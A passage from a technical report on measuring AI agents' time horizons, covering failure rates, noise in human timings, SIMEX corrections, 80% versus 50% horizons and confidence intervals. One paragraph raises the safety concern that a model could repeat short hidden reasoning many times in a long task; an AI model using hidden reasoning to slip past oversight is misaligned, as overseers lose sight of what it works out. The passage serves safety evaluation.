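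In a reply, Ord welcomed the idea of varying difficulty but thought it more natural to assume that an agent faces every subtask in turn, not only the hardest. According to the post, the half-life curve leaves out recovery from small errors, and the hardest-subtask theory does not account for failures on easier steps. The roughly correct slope is only weak evidence for the hardest-subtask theory, because the slope depends on the mix of tasks, as described earlier, and many other explanations would also allow values near 1.

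### Whether failures become rarer during a task

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. The half-life curve is the special case k = 1. If each success curve describes how an agent gets through a task, a k below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The Weibull curves predict more success than the half-life curve on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones.

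Ord noted that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he preferred the Weibull because he thought it more plausible before considering the fit. The time horizon for 99% reliability was about 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve, and METR's data could not settle which curve was right.

The risk of failure can fall in the overall curve even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 minute and the other half 9 minutes, each with a constant failure rate. An agent then succeeds on 46% of 3-minute tasks and 32% of 6-minute tasks. The first 3 minutes reduce success to 46%, but the next 3 reduce it only to 70% of that. The overall risk falls because the agent has already failed most of the tasks with the higher failure rate, not because it has become more reliable.

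Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity applies to any logistic curve in log time with a slope of 1 or less. Such a curve could come from tasks with different constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the risk of failure rises during the task. No amount of data on average success at each human time can distinguish the two.

Repeated runs can help distinguish them. If a task's failure rate is constant, two successful runs of a 3-minute task are as likely as one successful run of a 6-minute task with the same rate. The curve for the chance that both runs succeed should therefore be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of human time. A smaller shift suggests a rising failure rate, and a larger shift suggests a falling one. This assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

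Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk in METR's data. In the older release, the five strongest models all had shifts significantly below one doubling, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. GPT-5's shift was 0.30. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five strong models, and three had shifts significantly below one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strong models in the newer release did. But none did on tasks with measured human times alone, and none of the six that Zhao could test on tasks with estimated times alone did either. The older release is less sensitive to the choice of tasks, since three of its five strongest models still had shifts significantly below one on tasks with measured times.

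Even a small shift could mean either that errors accumulate as an agent works or that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need for them. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because no task appears at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length in a controlled study of 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, a constant chance of failure per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the rest, success dropped abruptly, with strong models staying near 100% up to a critical length. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

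These results support a constant failure rate within many types of task, which is compatible with a more gradual decline across a mixed suite. They are harder to apply to answer-only tests, because a model that produces a single token has no series of written steps on which to fail or recover, so minutes of human time don't correspond to stages of its work. Researchers could still run a similar experiment by lengthening one kind of puzzle a step at a time, requiring a one-token answer each time, and checking whether success falls steadily, levels off or drops at a certain length. Because the subject and answer format would be fixed, a dip near five minutes could not come from a change in the mix of benchmarks.

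## Errors in the human times

The success curves so far were fitted as if every human time were exact. But a task's human time is often one person's measured time or a researcher's guess, and either can be several times too long or too short. Random errors, which make times too long about as often as too short, flatten the curve, while errors that mostly go in one direction shift or bend it.

### How noise flattens the curve

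Errors in the human times can make the fitted curve shallower even though the model is the same. The example curve, with its 3-minute horizon and slope of 1, predicts 80% success on tasks that take people exactly 45 seconds. If half of the tasks labelled as 45 seconds really take 15 seconds and the other half take 2 minutes and 15 seconds, the model solves 92% of the first half and 57% of the second, or 75% overall. The same threefold errors raise the success rate at 12 minutes from 20% to 25%. At 3 minutes the gains and losses cancel, and success stays at 50%.

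METR estimated these errors in its own suite. For tasks that several people completed, it compared each person's time with the geometric mean, and about 80% of single timings were within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length. For tasks with both an early estimate and later timings, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. METR assumes that the logarithm of the error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n timings divides the 0.78 by √n.

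When normal noise with standard deviation s blurs a logistic curve, the result is very close to another logistic curve. A common approximation for the new slope is

β′ = β / √(1 + 0.35 β² s²).

For the 3-minute curve, it gives the following results.

| Source of the human time | s | Slope | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact time | 0 | 1 | 45 seconds |
| Mean of three timings | 0.45 | 0.97 | 43 seconds |
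| One timing | 0.78 | 0.91 | 39 seconds |
| Estimate | 1.05 | 0.85 | 35 seconds |

The 50% time horizon is 3 minutes in every row, but the 80% horizon shrinks because a shallower curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

The normal distribution may understate the largest errors. Korenblit refitted METR's individual timings and found that they have heavier tails than METR's model allows, mostly because some people take far longer than others. Large errors affect the fit disproportionately. If someone labels a hard question as taking 1 second, a language model's failure on it lowers the slope just as failing an easy question would.

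But noise can't explain every shallow curve. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge language models' answers on thousands of text-based work tasks. The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. They calculated that noise could account for this difference only if the median error in the times were a factor of 5.5. METR's noise model implies a median error of a factor of about 1.7 for a single timing and 2 for an estimate.

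### Why the 50% horizon moves near the edge

The table above assumes Berkson error, in which the true times scatter around the recorded ones. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives an example from radon research, in which researchers assigned the average for an area to people there without their own measurement. A stopwatch usually produces classical error instead, in which the recorded times scatter around the true time.

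With classical error, extreme values tend to be exaggerated. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose timings happened to come out too long, and METR thinks that this is probably true of most of its longest tasks. The effect depends on the reliability ratio, which is the variance of the true log times divided by the variance of the recorded ones. If the true log times have a standard deviation of 2, about the spread of the invented six-task list, and the noise has one of 1.05, the ratio is

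4 / (4 + 1.10) = 0.78.

The slope then falls from 1 to about 0.69, further than with Berkson error. The 50% horizon also moves, unless it lies in the middle of the task times. The next table shows the effect of the same noise on the 3-minute curve in three suites, assuming the true log times are normally distributed.

| Middle of the suite | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
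| 30 seconds | 4 min 55 s | 39 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 3 min | 24 seconds |
| 18 minutes | 1 min 50 s | 15 seconds |

In the first suite, a recorded time of 4 minutes and 55 seconds is unusually long, so it is probably too high. Tasks with that recorded time typically actually take 3 minutes, and the model solves half of them. In the third suite, short recorded times are unusual, so they are probably too low.

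A narrower range of tasks makes the flattening worse. If the true log times have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the same noise reduces the slope to 0.44. Epidemiologists sometimes correct for this by dividing the fitted slope by the reliability ratio. According to *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures*, this works in logistic regression when either the outcome is rare or little uncertainty remains about the true value. Neither condition holds here, and dividing 0.69 by 0.78 gives 0.88, which is still too low.

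The suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon, so noise should affect its 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks, so noise probably inflates its 50% horizon too.

### METR's correction

METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate what the horizons would be without noise. Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, so the method involves adding more noise, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR's version has four steps.

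1. Choose a noise level λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much noise variance as the data are thought to contain already.
2. Multiply the human times by random errors of that size, and repeat this to make 200 noisy datasets.
3. Refit the success curve to each dataset and compare the new horizons with the original one.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, fit the formula (new horizon) / (original horizon) = e^(bλ), and extend it back to λ = −1.

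The original data have λ = 0 and contain one unit of noise, so λ = −1 corresponds to no noise. In the suite centred on 30 seconds, the original estimate is 4 minutes and 55 seconds. Adding a second unit of noise multiplies it by 1.64, to about 8 minutes. Dividing the original estimate by 1.64 gives 3 minutes, the correct value.

On METR's data, the correction shortens Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, and lengthens its 80% horizon by 9%. When all models share a slope, the correction shortens the 50% horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours and 51 minutes. The two methods' estimates differed by about 30% before the correction and are almost equal after it, which suggests that noise caused much of the difference. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changes the 50% horizons but consistently lengthens the 80% horizons.

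These corrections are very uncertain. When METR added one unit of noise to Opus 4.6's data, the model's horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. METR roughly estimates that the strongest models' 50% horizons should be cut by about 30% to correct for noise, but it can't rule out a cut anywhere from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, METR capped all human times at 8 hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

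The accuracy of SIMEX also depends on the kind of error. Zhao shows that adding noise has a similar effect whether the original error was classical or Berkson, so SIMEX can't distinguish the two. If the suite centred on 30 seconds had only Berkson error, its original estimate of 3 minutes would already be right. Adding noise would still lengthen it to 4 minutes and 55 seconds, and SIMEX would wrongly reduce it to 1 minute and 50 seconds. METR's data probably contain both kinds, since the error in a careful estimate is more like Berkson error than the error in a stopwatch reading is. The true correction may therefore be smaller than the one SIMEX gives.

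METR added no noise to the human times for its 66 single-step tasks, because it had timed them differently and they make almost no difference to the results it was interested in. That is reasonable for a model with a time horizon of hours, but errors in the shortest times matter much more when the horizon is seconds or a few minutes.

### Timing short tasks

A 10-second delay in starting or stopping a timer is trivial on an hour-long task but triples the recorded time of a 5-second question. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds, which is unacceptable for tasks that take less than 2 seconds, so they built a separate web application for the single-step tasks. Its timer starts after the person reads the general instructions and stops when they choose an answer. METR employees completed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three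 times.

A fixed delay distorts the curve differently from random noise. Adding 10 seconds to every human time would lengthen the example model's 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 3 minutes and 10 seconds, and its 80% horizon from 45 seconds to 55, a larger proportional increase. The curve becomes steeper because the delay moves the shortest tasks closer to the rest on the logarithmic scale.

Reading time is harder to separate from the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task with a human time of 5 minutes could therefore involve anywhere from 1 minute 15 seconds to 3 minutes 45 seconds of actual work. Reading the question is arguably part of solving it, but a long passage followed by an easy question takes a person minutes without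 requiring much reasoning. A model that answers such questions correctly gets a longer horizon partly because people read slowly.

Rounding also matters more for short tasks. A time rounded to 1 minute could be anything from 30 to 90 seconds, a threefold range, while rounding an hour-long task to the nearest minute changes it by less than 1%. The June 2026 study apparently gave every question in its A-level benchmark the same time, which is an extreme form of rounding.

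### Bias and the SWE-bench comparison

Random errors in the human times partly average out across tasks, but a bias doesn't. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon will also be doubled. The slope stays the same, so you can't detect the bias from it.

The choice of whom to time is one source of bias. METR notes on its time horizons page that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about the context than professionals who do similar work every day. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' results were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the staff's.

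Counting only successful attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction, making hard tasks look shorter, because people who failed might have succeeded with more time. METR notes that a failed attempt of several hours could count as evidence that the task takes even longer. But many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. For example, METR's payment scheme gave them an incentive to guess or to give up early and move on to another task. METR thinks different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

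A bias that affects short and long tasks differently is more harmful than one that affects them equally, because it changes the slope and distorts comparisons between models. Kwa and colleagues encountered this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Annotators had sorted the problems into four ranges by how long they would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each range as the human time, which gave 3.9 minutes for problems of "less than 15 minutes".

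They then timed people on four of those problems and recorded 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed value. Two problems from the 1-to-4-hour range took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The measured times of the two groups therefore differ by a factor of only 4, rather than the assumed 31. A curve fitted to the assumed times is too shallow because it spreads the same fall in success over a much wider range of times.

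The weakest models' horizons differed most from those on METR's own tasks.

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes |
| o1 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes |

Claude 3 Opus's horizon on SWE-bench is below 3.9 minutes, the shortest human time in the set. It was estimated by extending the fitted curve beyond the data, and because that curve is too shallow, the estimate is even shorter. Underestimating the weaker models' horizons also makes progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Errors in the human times may not explain the whole difference, since Kwa and colleagues timed people on only six problems and the two sets of tasks differ in other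 ways. But the comparison shows that human times can seem plausible and still make an estimated horizon of a few minutes badly wrong.

### Human times in the June 2026 study

Ward and colleagues add random variation to the human times, using a noise model that they fit to all their questions. They refit the horizons 10,000 times with this variation, also resampling the benchmarks, questions and runs. In their announcement, they don't give the size of the noise or explain whether estimated times receive more of it than measured ones. They don't model any noise for the scale based on o3-mini's reasoning tokens, even though the token count varies between attempts.

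Varying the times makes the intervals better reflect uncertainty in those times, but it doesn't remove the flattening of the curve. The recorded times are already noisy, and each refit adds more noise, as in the simulation step of SIMEX. In the suite centred on 3 minutes, one extra unit of classical noise would reduce the slope from 0.69 to about 0.53 and the 80% horizon from 24 seconds to 13. The refits can show how sensitive a horizon is to noise, but their average isn't a corrected estimate. A correction would have to extrapolate back toward zero noise.

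The times that Claude Opus 4.7 estimated are a greater concern, because a model may misjudge a whole type of question in the same way. Independent errors on each question largely cancel in a big benchmark, but a shared error doesn't. Resampling benchmarks helps if the model misjudges only a few of them. If the model overestimates all human times by the same factor, every resampled horizon is too long.

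*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) tested estimates of this kind from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and also gave the models example tasks for calibration. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates covered too narrow a range and distinguished poorly between longer tasks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they ranked the tasks roughly correctly but were consistently too long. Part of the excess may be because Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each challenge, and that team is likely to be faster than a typical expert.

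Both errors would affect an answer-only horizon. If the estimates are twice the true times, the horizon doubles. If they span too narrow a range, the curve is too steep and the horizon moves towards the middle of the estimates. For example, if a model's estimates halved every task's distance from 10 minutes on the logarithmic scale, a true horizon of 3 minutes would appear as about 5 minutes and 30 seconds, and the slope would double. Ward and colleagues used a different model and mostly shorter questions, so their errors may be smaller. Their growth trend is similar when they use only measured times, but this does little to show whether the 3-minute figure is right.

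Liu and colleagues propose inferring human times from which models solve each task, after calibrating the scale on METR's timings. On Cybench, 92% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded times, which was much more accurate than the language models' direct estimates. The method is less suitable for fitting a success curve, because it assigns long human times to tasks that models often fail. Success would then fall with human time partly because of how the times were inferred. Timing a few people on a random sample of questions from each benchmark would avoid this problem and reveal a shared bias that resampling can't detect.

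## Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

Noise in the human times shortens the 80% time horizon even when it leaves the 50% horizon alone, because the 80% horizon depends on the slope of the curve as well as on its midpoint. The exact relation follows from the formula for the curve. If the predicted success rate is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), then

1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β.

Raising both sides to the power 1/β and multiplying by h gives the human time at which the model succeeds at any chosen rate p:

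t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h whatever the slope β. At 80%, the bracket equals ¼, so the horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). For a 50% horizon of 3 minutes, this gives the following.

| Slope | 80% time horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 seconds | 16 |
| 0.7 | 25 seconds | 7.2 |
| 1 | 45 seconds | 4 |
| 1.5 | 71 seconds | 2.5 |
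| 2 | 90 seconds | 2 |

Any error in the slope therefore affects the 80% horizon, whether it comes from slips on easy tasks, noisy times or the penalty that METR once used. The effect is larger for shallow curves. If the true slope is 1 and the fit gives 0.8, the 80% horizon falls from 45 seconds to 32. The same 20% underestimate halves the horizon when the true slope is 0.5 and the fit gives 0.4.

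An 80% horizon can even fall when a model gets better. For the invented list of six tasks, the fitted curve has a 50% horizon of 3 minutes 3 seconds and an 80% horizon of 64 seconds. If the model also solved the one-hour problem in two of its eight runs, the 50% horizon would rise to about 4 minutes 9 seconds, but the 80% horizon would drop to 48 seconds, even though the results on the short tasks stayed the same. METR acknowledges that its 80% horizon, which began as something of an afterthought, has this weakness.

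### Published 80% horizons for answer-only responses

Ward and colleagues announced only 50% horizons, without the slopes needed to convert them to 80% horizons. A slope between 0.5 and 1 would put GPT-5.5's 80% horizon between 11 and 45 seconds. Varied data are scarce at those lengths because METR's suite has a gap there and many of the shortest questions in the June 2026 suite are simple arithmetic.

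The follow-up on GPT-6 Astra does include 80% horizons, along with the slopes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports four fits.

| Benchmarks in the fit | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer | 0.276 | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| Short-answer, plus ten imaginary ones | 0.554 | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Short-answer and longer-answer | 0.256 | 4.1 hours | 1.1 minutes |
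| Short-answer and longer-answer, plus ten imaginary ones | 0.526 | 25.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

Adding the imaginary benchmarks to the short-answer set lengthens the 80% horizon by half, even though they contain only failures. This is the opposite of the effect in the invented example. Failures on very long tasks make the curve steeper, and a steeper curve predicts more success on short tasks.

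The 80% horizon also varies less than the 50% horizon, ranging from 1 to 1.8 minutes rather than from 19 minutes to 4 hours. The suite has questions at the length where Astra's success rate falls below 80%, but finding where it falls below 50% requires longer questions than the suite has. So a 50% horizon isn't always more reliable than an 80% one. The 80% estimate of 60 seconds is still rough, with a 95% interval from 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes.

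That figure also averages over very uneven results. Astra scored 100% on the causal-reasoning and multi-step lookup benchmarks, 24% on crosswords and 15% on KenKen, a kind of number puzzle. Because Astra solves nearly all the questions of some kinds and few of others, an 80% horizon of about a minute doesn't mean that it has an 80% chance of solving any given one-minute question.

### Evidence from agents that reason in writing

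Most of the evidence on 80% horizons comes from METR's agents, which can write out their reasoning and use tools. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which by the formula corresponds to slopes between 1 and 0.77. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

Kwa and colleagues calculated the 80% trend to check whether the choice of 50% affected their result, but the two trends are less independent than they look. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

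ln t₈₀ = ln h − (ln 4)/β.

If slopes don't drift from one generation of models to the next, the last term is constant and both horizons must double at the same rate. If the fit uses a shared slope, the rates will match regardless of the data. The agreement between the two rates is evidence that slopes had no strong trend up to early 2025, but it is not a second measurement of progress.

The gap has been wider for some later models. A reader's comment on the blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists the ratio of the two horizons as 3.5 for GPT-3.5, between 4.3 and 6.8 for OpenAI's later models, and 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The last ratio is probably somewhat too large, because METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate before correcting its regularization mistake. But Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of about 10 even after the correction, with horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes.

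Some of this gap may come from the fitting method. METR's alternative fits often lengthened recent models' 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two, while shortening their 50% horizons. A curve that became steeper around a point between the two horizons would produce both changes. For example, when METR erased Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the new curve was steeper and crossed the original at a human time of about 5 hours, where both predict a little over 60% success. The new curve is higher for shorter tasks, which lengthens the 80% horizon, and lower for longer tasks, which shortens the 50% horizon. The ratio between the horizons falls from about 10 to a little over 4.

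If an answer-only model's 50% horizon is in the middle of its task suite, a change in the fitted curve's slope should move the 80% horizon a lot but the 50% horizon only a little.

The choice of tasks matters too. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but their 80% horizons generally changed by more. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. METR's figures imply that its 80% horizon fell too, from about 70 minutes to 51.

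### Are published 80% horizons ten times too long?

Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. He distinguishes two meanings of "80% success". The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly picked task of that length. Moss says that METR reported something close to the typical horizon, but that predicting success on a new task requires the marginal one.

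The 80% horizon on tasks of typical difficulty can be much longer than the 80% horizon averaged over all tasks. For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 2 on typical tasks, which makes its 80% horizon 90 seconds. Suppose also that half the tasks at every length are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long. The model then succeeds on only 56% of 90-second tasks, because it fails most of the hard ones. Its average success rate reaches 80% at 29 seconds, where it solves nearly all the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. The 50% horizon is 3 minutes under both definitions, because the easy and hard halves balance there.

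The distinction is sound, but METR's method fits one curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard together, so it doesn't compute the typical horizon. Fitting a plain logistic curve to this example's average success rates at the six task lengths in the invented list gives an 80% horizon of 39 seconds, much closer to the marginal value of 29 seconds than to the typical value of 90 seconds. It differs from the marginal value because the averaged curve isn't exactly logistic.

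METR staff made the same point in the comments and added that they can't compute a typical horizon because they never estimate an average difficulty for each task length. Moss agreed that the label was wrong but doubted that METR's fit gives the marginal horizon either.

Moss's estimates still need explaining. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss's model gives 21 minutes for the typical version and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one. If METR's fit is roughly marginal, Moss's marginal estimate should have been close to 15 minutes.

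A statistician who works with METR suggested that errors in estimated human times shorten the marginal horizon in Moss's model. The model includes tasks whose human times are only estimates, but it uses a single measure of how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length, so it counts those errors as real variation in difficulty. The statistician had built a similar model that treats timed and estimated tasks separately. For recent language models, it gives marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones, although its 50% horizons are often somewhat longer too.

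Sonnet's results on short tasks give a rough check on its 80% horizon. A logistic curve with Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes predicts 87% success on 10-second tasks. With METR's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, it predicts 99.7%. In Kwa and colleagues' data, Sonnet's average on tasks of under a minute rounds to 100%. This favours METR's figure, but the evidence is weak because those tasks come from only five families of simple questions.

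The grounds that Moss gave therefore don't support the claim of a tenfold overestimate. The exchange still gives reason to be cautious about 80% horizons. Two careful models of much the same data, both meant to estimate the marginal horizon, gave results that differ by more than a factor of ten because their assumptions about the human times differ. Moss thinks that with one published time per task, the answer depends mostly on such assumptions.

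### Matching the success rate to the question

The 50% horizon is usually the headline figure because its formula doesn't contain the slope, which is statistically convenient. Many practical questions, however, call for a different success rate.

A low success rate is appropriate when one success is enough and failures do little harm. For instance, a person using a model to look for a security flaw can test each suggestion and discard the bad ones. The 20% horizon is h × 4^(1/β), so it is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 80% horizon is shorter. If the 50% horizon is 3 minutes, the 20% horizon is 12 minutes with a slope of 1 and 48 minutes with a slope of 0.5.

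The same reasoning applies to some safety concerns behind answer-only tests. In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader pointed out that a model could repeat a short piece of hidden reasoning many times during a long task. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a model that fails a question once usually fails it again. But a safety team that wants to know what a model might occasionally work out through hidden reasoning should consider tasks longer than the 50% horizon.

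A high success rate is appropriate when a task has many steps and all of them must succeed. Adams points out in a short online post that success rates multiply across a chain of steps. At 80% per step, the chance of completing ten steps is 11%. The model needs 93% per step to have an even chance of completing all ten. On the example curve, with its 3-minute horizon and slope of 1, that limits each step to about 13 seconds of human time. An even chance of completing a hundred steps requires 99.3% per step, which limits each step to just over a second.

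These calculations assume that steps are independent and that there is no way to recover from mistakes, and Adams acknowledges that real steps aren't independent. A model that detects its mistakes can complete a task with a lower success rate per step. METR thinks some tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to detect are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

### Why 95% and 99% horizons are out of reach

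The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but at high rates the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 3 minutes and an 80% horizon of 45 seconds.

| Curve | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 9.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Weibull | 7.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Cauchy | 0.3 seconds | 2 trillionths of a second |

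The logistic curve can also give absurd results. With a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, its 99% horizon is 0.02 seconds, which is too short for a person to read the question.

Measuring reliability directly would take far more data. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them mislabelled or broken. Smaller sets are not enough. A model that succeeds 98% of the time has a 26% chance of completing all 66 short tasks in METR's suite, so a perfect score there can't distinguish 98% from 99%. With 300 tasks, its chance of a perfect score is 0.2%. According to METR's results page, the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time.

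METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. This is a weak argument, since both trends come from the same two-parameter curves.

Answer-only tests have an advantage here because short questions take little compute to run. Astra answered 5,250 causal-reasoning questions and 4,500 on the Sally-Anne test, which asks what a character with a false belief will do. These samples are large enough to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99% on those two kinds of question. They are weak evidence of accuracy on one-minute questions in general, because thousands of variations on one puzzle are no substitute for hundreds of different tasks.

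### Comparing models with people instead

Any fixed success rate is somewhat arbitrary, because people don't succeed at a constant rate either. Kwa and colleagues found that people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the short tasks and 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. Compared with those rates, an 80% threshold is lenient for tasks of a few seconds and demanding for tasks of several hours.

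*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as people. This is the length at which the model's curve crosses a curve fitted to human results. If the model has horizon h_m and slope β_m, and people have h_p and β_p, the curves cross where

ln t = (β_m ln h_m − β_p ln h_p) / (β_m − β_p).

METR's human participants have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5, but the humans' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 is therefore more reliable than the humans on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. The task length at which models and humans are equally reliable doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

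Calculating where two curves cross involves dividing by the difference between their slopes, so the result is extremely unstable when the slopes are close. The slope per doubling of human time is 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people, and the two curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this number seriously. It then supposes that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's human curve predicts, which lowers the crossing point to 35.9 minutes. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because of the incentives in its payment scheme.

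Comparing success rates at each length would avoid the unstable division. For answer-only responses, whose 80% horizons are a minute or two at most, the relevant human success rate may be closer to 95% than to 80%. To check this, researchers would have to time people on the same questions and record both right and wrong answers.

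## Confidence intervals for a horizon of a few minutes and for its doubling time

Researchers estimate a time horizon from a limited set of tasks, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval describes how much the number could vary. The procedure for computing it captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies if its assumptions hold. GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon is 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, which is very wide for a suite with tens of thousands of questions.

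### A formula for the uncertainty

Let x be the natural logarithm of a task's human time, and let w = p(1 − p), where p is the success rate that the curve predicts for the task. If the runs are independent and the logistic curve is right, the variance of the logarithm of a horizon is approximately

Var(ln t_p) = (1/β²) × [ 1/Σw + (ln t_p − x̄)² / Σw(x − x̄)² ].

Here t_p is the horizon at the chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The sums are over all runs, and x̄ is the average of x weighted by w, which marks the centre of the informative data.

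The weight w measures how much information a run provides. It is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time, 0.09 at 90% success and 0.01 at 99%. The term 1/Σw is the variance of the curve's height, in log-odds, at the centre of the data. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope. If the slope is slightly wrong, the curve tilts around the centre, so the error grows with the horizon's distance from it. This error is smaller when the tasks cover a wide range of lengths, because the slope is then estimated more precisely. Dividing by β² converts the variance in height into a variance in log time. When the curve is shallow, a small error in height moves the horizon a long way.

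Suppose the horizon is 3 minutes, the slope is 1 and the average weight is 0.2. If the horizon is also at the centre of the data, the slope term is zero.

| Independent tasks | Σw | Standard error of ln h | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.1 to 8.0 minutes |
| 100 | 20 | 0.22 | 1.9 to 4.7 minutes |
| 500 | 100 | 0.10 | 2.5 to 3.6 minutes |

For 20 tasks, the limits of ln h are 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 above and below the estimate. Since e^0.98 is about 2.7, the horizon's limits are 3 minutes divided and multiplied by 2.7. Intervals for horizons are multiplicative because the curve is a function of log time. A symmetric interval in minutes would be 3 ± 2.9 for 20 tasks, and its lower limit would be negative for 10. A slope of 0.5 would double every standard error, so even 100 tasks would give an interval of 1.2 to 7.2 minutes.

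The invented list of six tasks has 48 runs. If the runs were independent, the formula would give an interval of 1.6 to 5.8 minutes for the 50% horizon, which is about 3 minutes. The slope term adds almost nothing here, because the centre of the data is also at about 3 minutes. For the 80% horizon of 64 seconds, the slope term is nearly as large as the other term, and the interval would be 27 seconds to 2 minutes 33 seconds.

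### Fieller and profile-likelihood intervals

The variance formula uses the delta method, which treats a curved relation as a straight line near the estimate. *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* compares it with Fieller's method. Both apply to time horizons because ln h is a ratio, a/β. If β is uncertain, the errors in this ratio are lopsided, because underestimating the slope can shift the horizon much more than overestimating it by the same amount. The delta method ignores this asymmetry and places the limits at equal distances from the estimate on the log scale.

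Pharmacologists fit a curve of response against dose and read off the ED50, the dose at which half the patients respond. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* calls this inverse regression. A 50% time horizon is the same calculation with human time in place of dose.

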